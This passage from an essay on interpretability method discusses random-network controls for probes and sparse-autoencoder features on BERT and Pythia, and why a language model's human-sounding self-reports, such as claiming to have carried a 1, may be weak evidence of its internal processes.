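A method can also produce a label when there is nothing to find, as it did with the dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. The researchers showed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each sentence was positive. Some of the correlations were statistically significant without a correction for the number of tests.

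A correction should remove those, but it wouldn't explain why a probe on the same activations also did better than chance. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words such as "awful". The probe finds real information, but that information was already in the input and the network didn't compute it.

The researchers therefore propose comparing the trained network with many randomised copies of it:

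p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In this test, probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but they did not significantly outperform probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly outperformed those on the copies only at the middle layers.

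Trained layers can pass this test. In a third experiment, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. The vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did clearly better. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since some of it may have come from the input. Rubin and colleagues' probe on an untrained model shows the same problem.

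Features need this kind of control too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation from a small number of features, to trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Another language model read texts that activated a feature, wrote a description of it, then used the description to judge which tokens in other texts would activate it. In the larger models, the descriptions often worked about as well for the randomised versions as for the trained ones.

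Features from randomised models tended to respond to one token or a few, even in the later layers. In trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens with depth, as one would expect if the model were computing something more abstract. The scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "responds to the word 'river'" can be accurate even for a feature in a randomised model.

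Korznikov and colleagues instead used trained models and kept parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. The descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. When they used the features to make specific changes to a model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. So features can have convincing labels, and even support successful interventions, without being the units the model uses.

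They also ran ordinary autoencoders on their artificial activations, where they knew the correct directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variation, but three of the four types found only 7% to 9% of the directions. A readable label and a good reconstruction are therefore not enough to justify using a feature to judge a self-report. These results don't refute any particular feature, though, and the evidence for Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature includes a complete grid of sums.

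### Human-sounding reports

A person in a scanner and a language model learned in different ways how to talk about thinking. People learn the words from others, but they presumably learn to apply them to themselves while in the states the words describe. A model is first trained to predict text, including many descriptions of people's thinking, so it will produce human-sounding reports whatever happens inside it.

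Claude's claim to have carried the 1 may have arisen this way. Batson suggests that a model gets its own practice at addition from texts such as one that mentions an event in 1971 and another 17 years later, where it has to predict the second year with no room to write out the steps.

If a model would say "I carried the 1" almost every time, whether or not it did, the Bayes factor is close to 1 and the report is almost no evidence that it did. People also give standard answers, as the shoppers did when explaining their choice of stockings. In people, this mainly affects what they say about the causes of their behaviour, but a model can equally have learned what to say about its present state.

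A model's correct report is better evidence when human text gives the model no basis for guessing what to report, as with Gregor Samsa's random preferences or the random words that Lindsey injected. This is rarely the case for everyday questions about how a model reached an answer.

### What the analogy is useful for

The comparison with brain scans helps newcomers quickly understand that researchers can measure what happens inside a model while it works. It also provides useful warnings. Vilas and colleagues note that cognitive neuroscience is the older field and has had time to confront many of the problems that interpretability researchers now face. Brain-imaging researchers knew about reverse inference, circular analysis and the dead salmon before anyone applied these ideas to language models.

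Defenders can also point out that people confabulate. Kahn reports that some AI experts dismiss worries about black boxes because human minds are often inscrutable too, and Batson gives the example of a judge who hands down a longer sentence because of hunger but would never write that in the ruling. This is a good reply to the claim that only machines give false explanations, but it does less to support trusting a model's self-reports, because it is also a reason to trust people's reports less. Kahn adds that people tend to think in broadly similar ways and make familiar mistakes, while a model can fail in ways that a person almost never would.

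Anthropic calls its tool a microscope, according to Perrigo. Unlike "brain scan", the term doesn't imply that anyone has matched what the tool shows to trustworthy reports. But a microscope shows objects that already exist, whereas the features this tool shows depend partly on the method used to find them. A closer comparison would be studying the brain of someone who had learned to talk about thinking mainly from books, if researchers could record that brain completely, rerun it and alter it at will.

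| | What transfers | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Measurements need labels from another source | Using the subject's reports as roughly trusted labels |
| Location | Reading patterns across many units | Expecting each concept to have its own region |
| Access | Finding where something happens does not explain how | The blur and delay of a scan, and the limits on intervening |
| Reverse inference | Activity can have several causes, and rare states produce many false alarms | Depending on published studies for the error rates |
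| Controls | Testing a method where there is nothing to find | Treating a random network as empty, since it still carries its input |
| Reports | Fluent, sincere-sounding explanations can be false | Taking human-sounding words as a sign of a human-like process |
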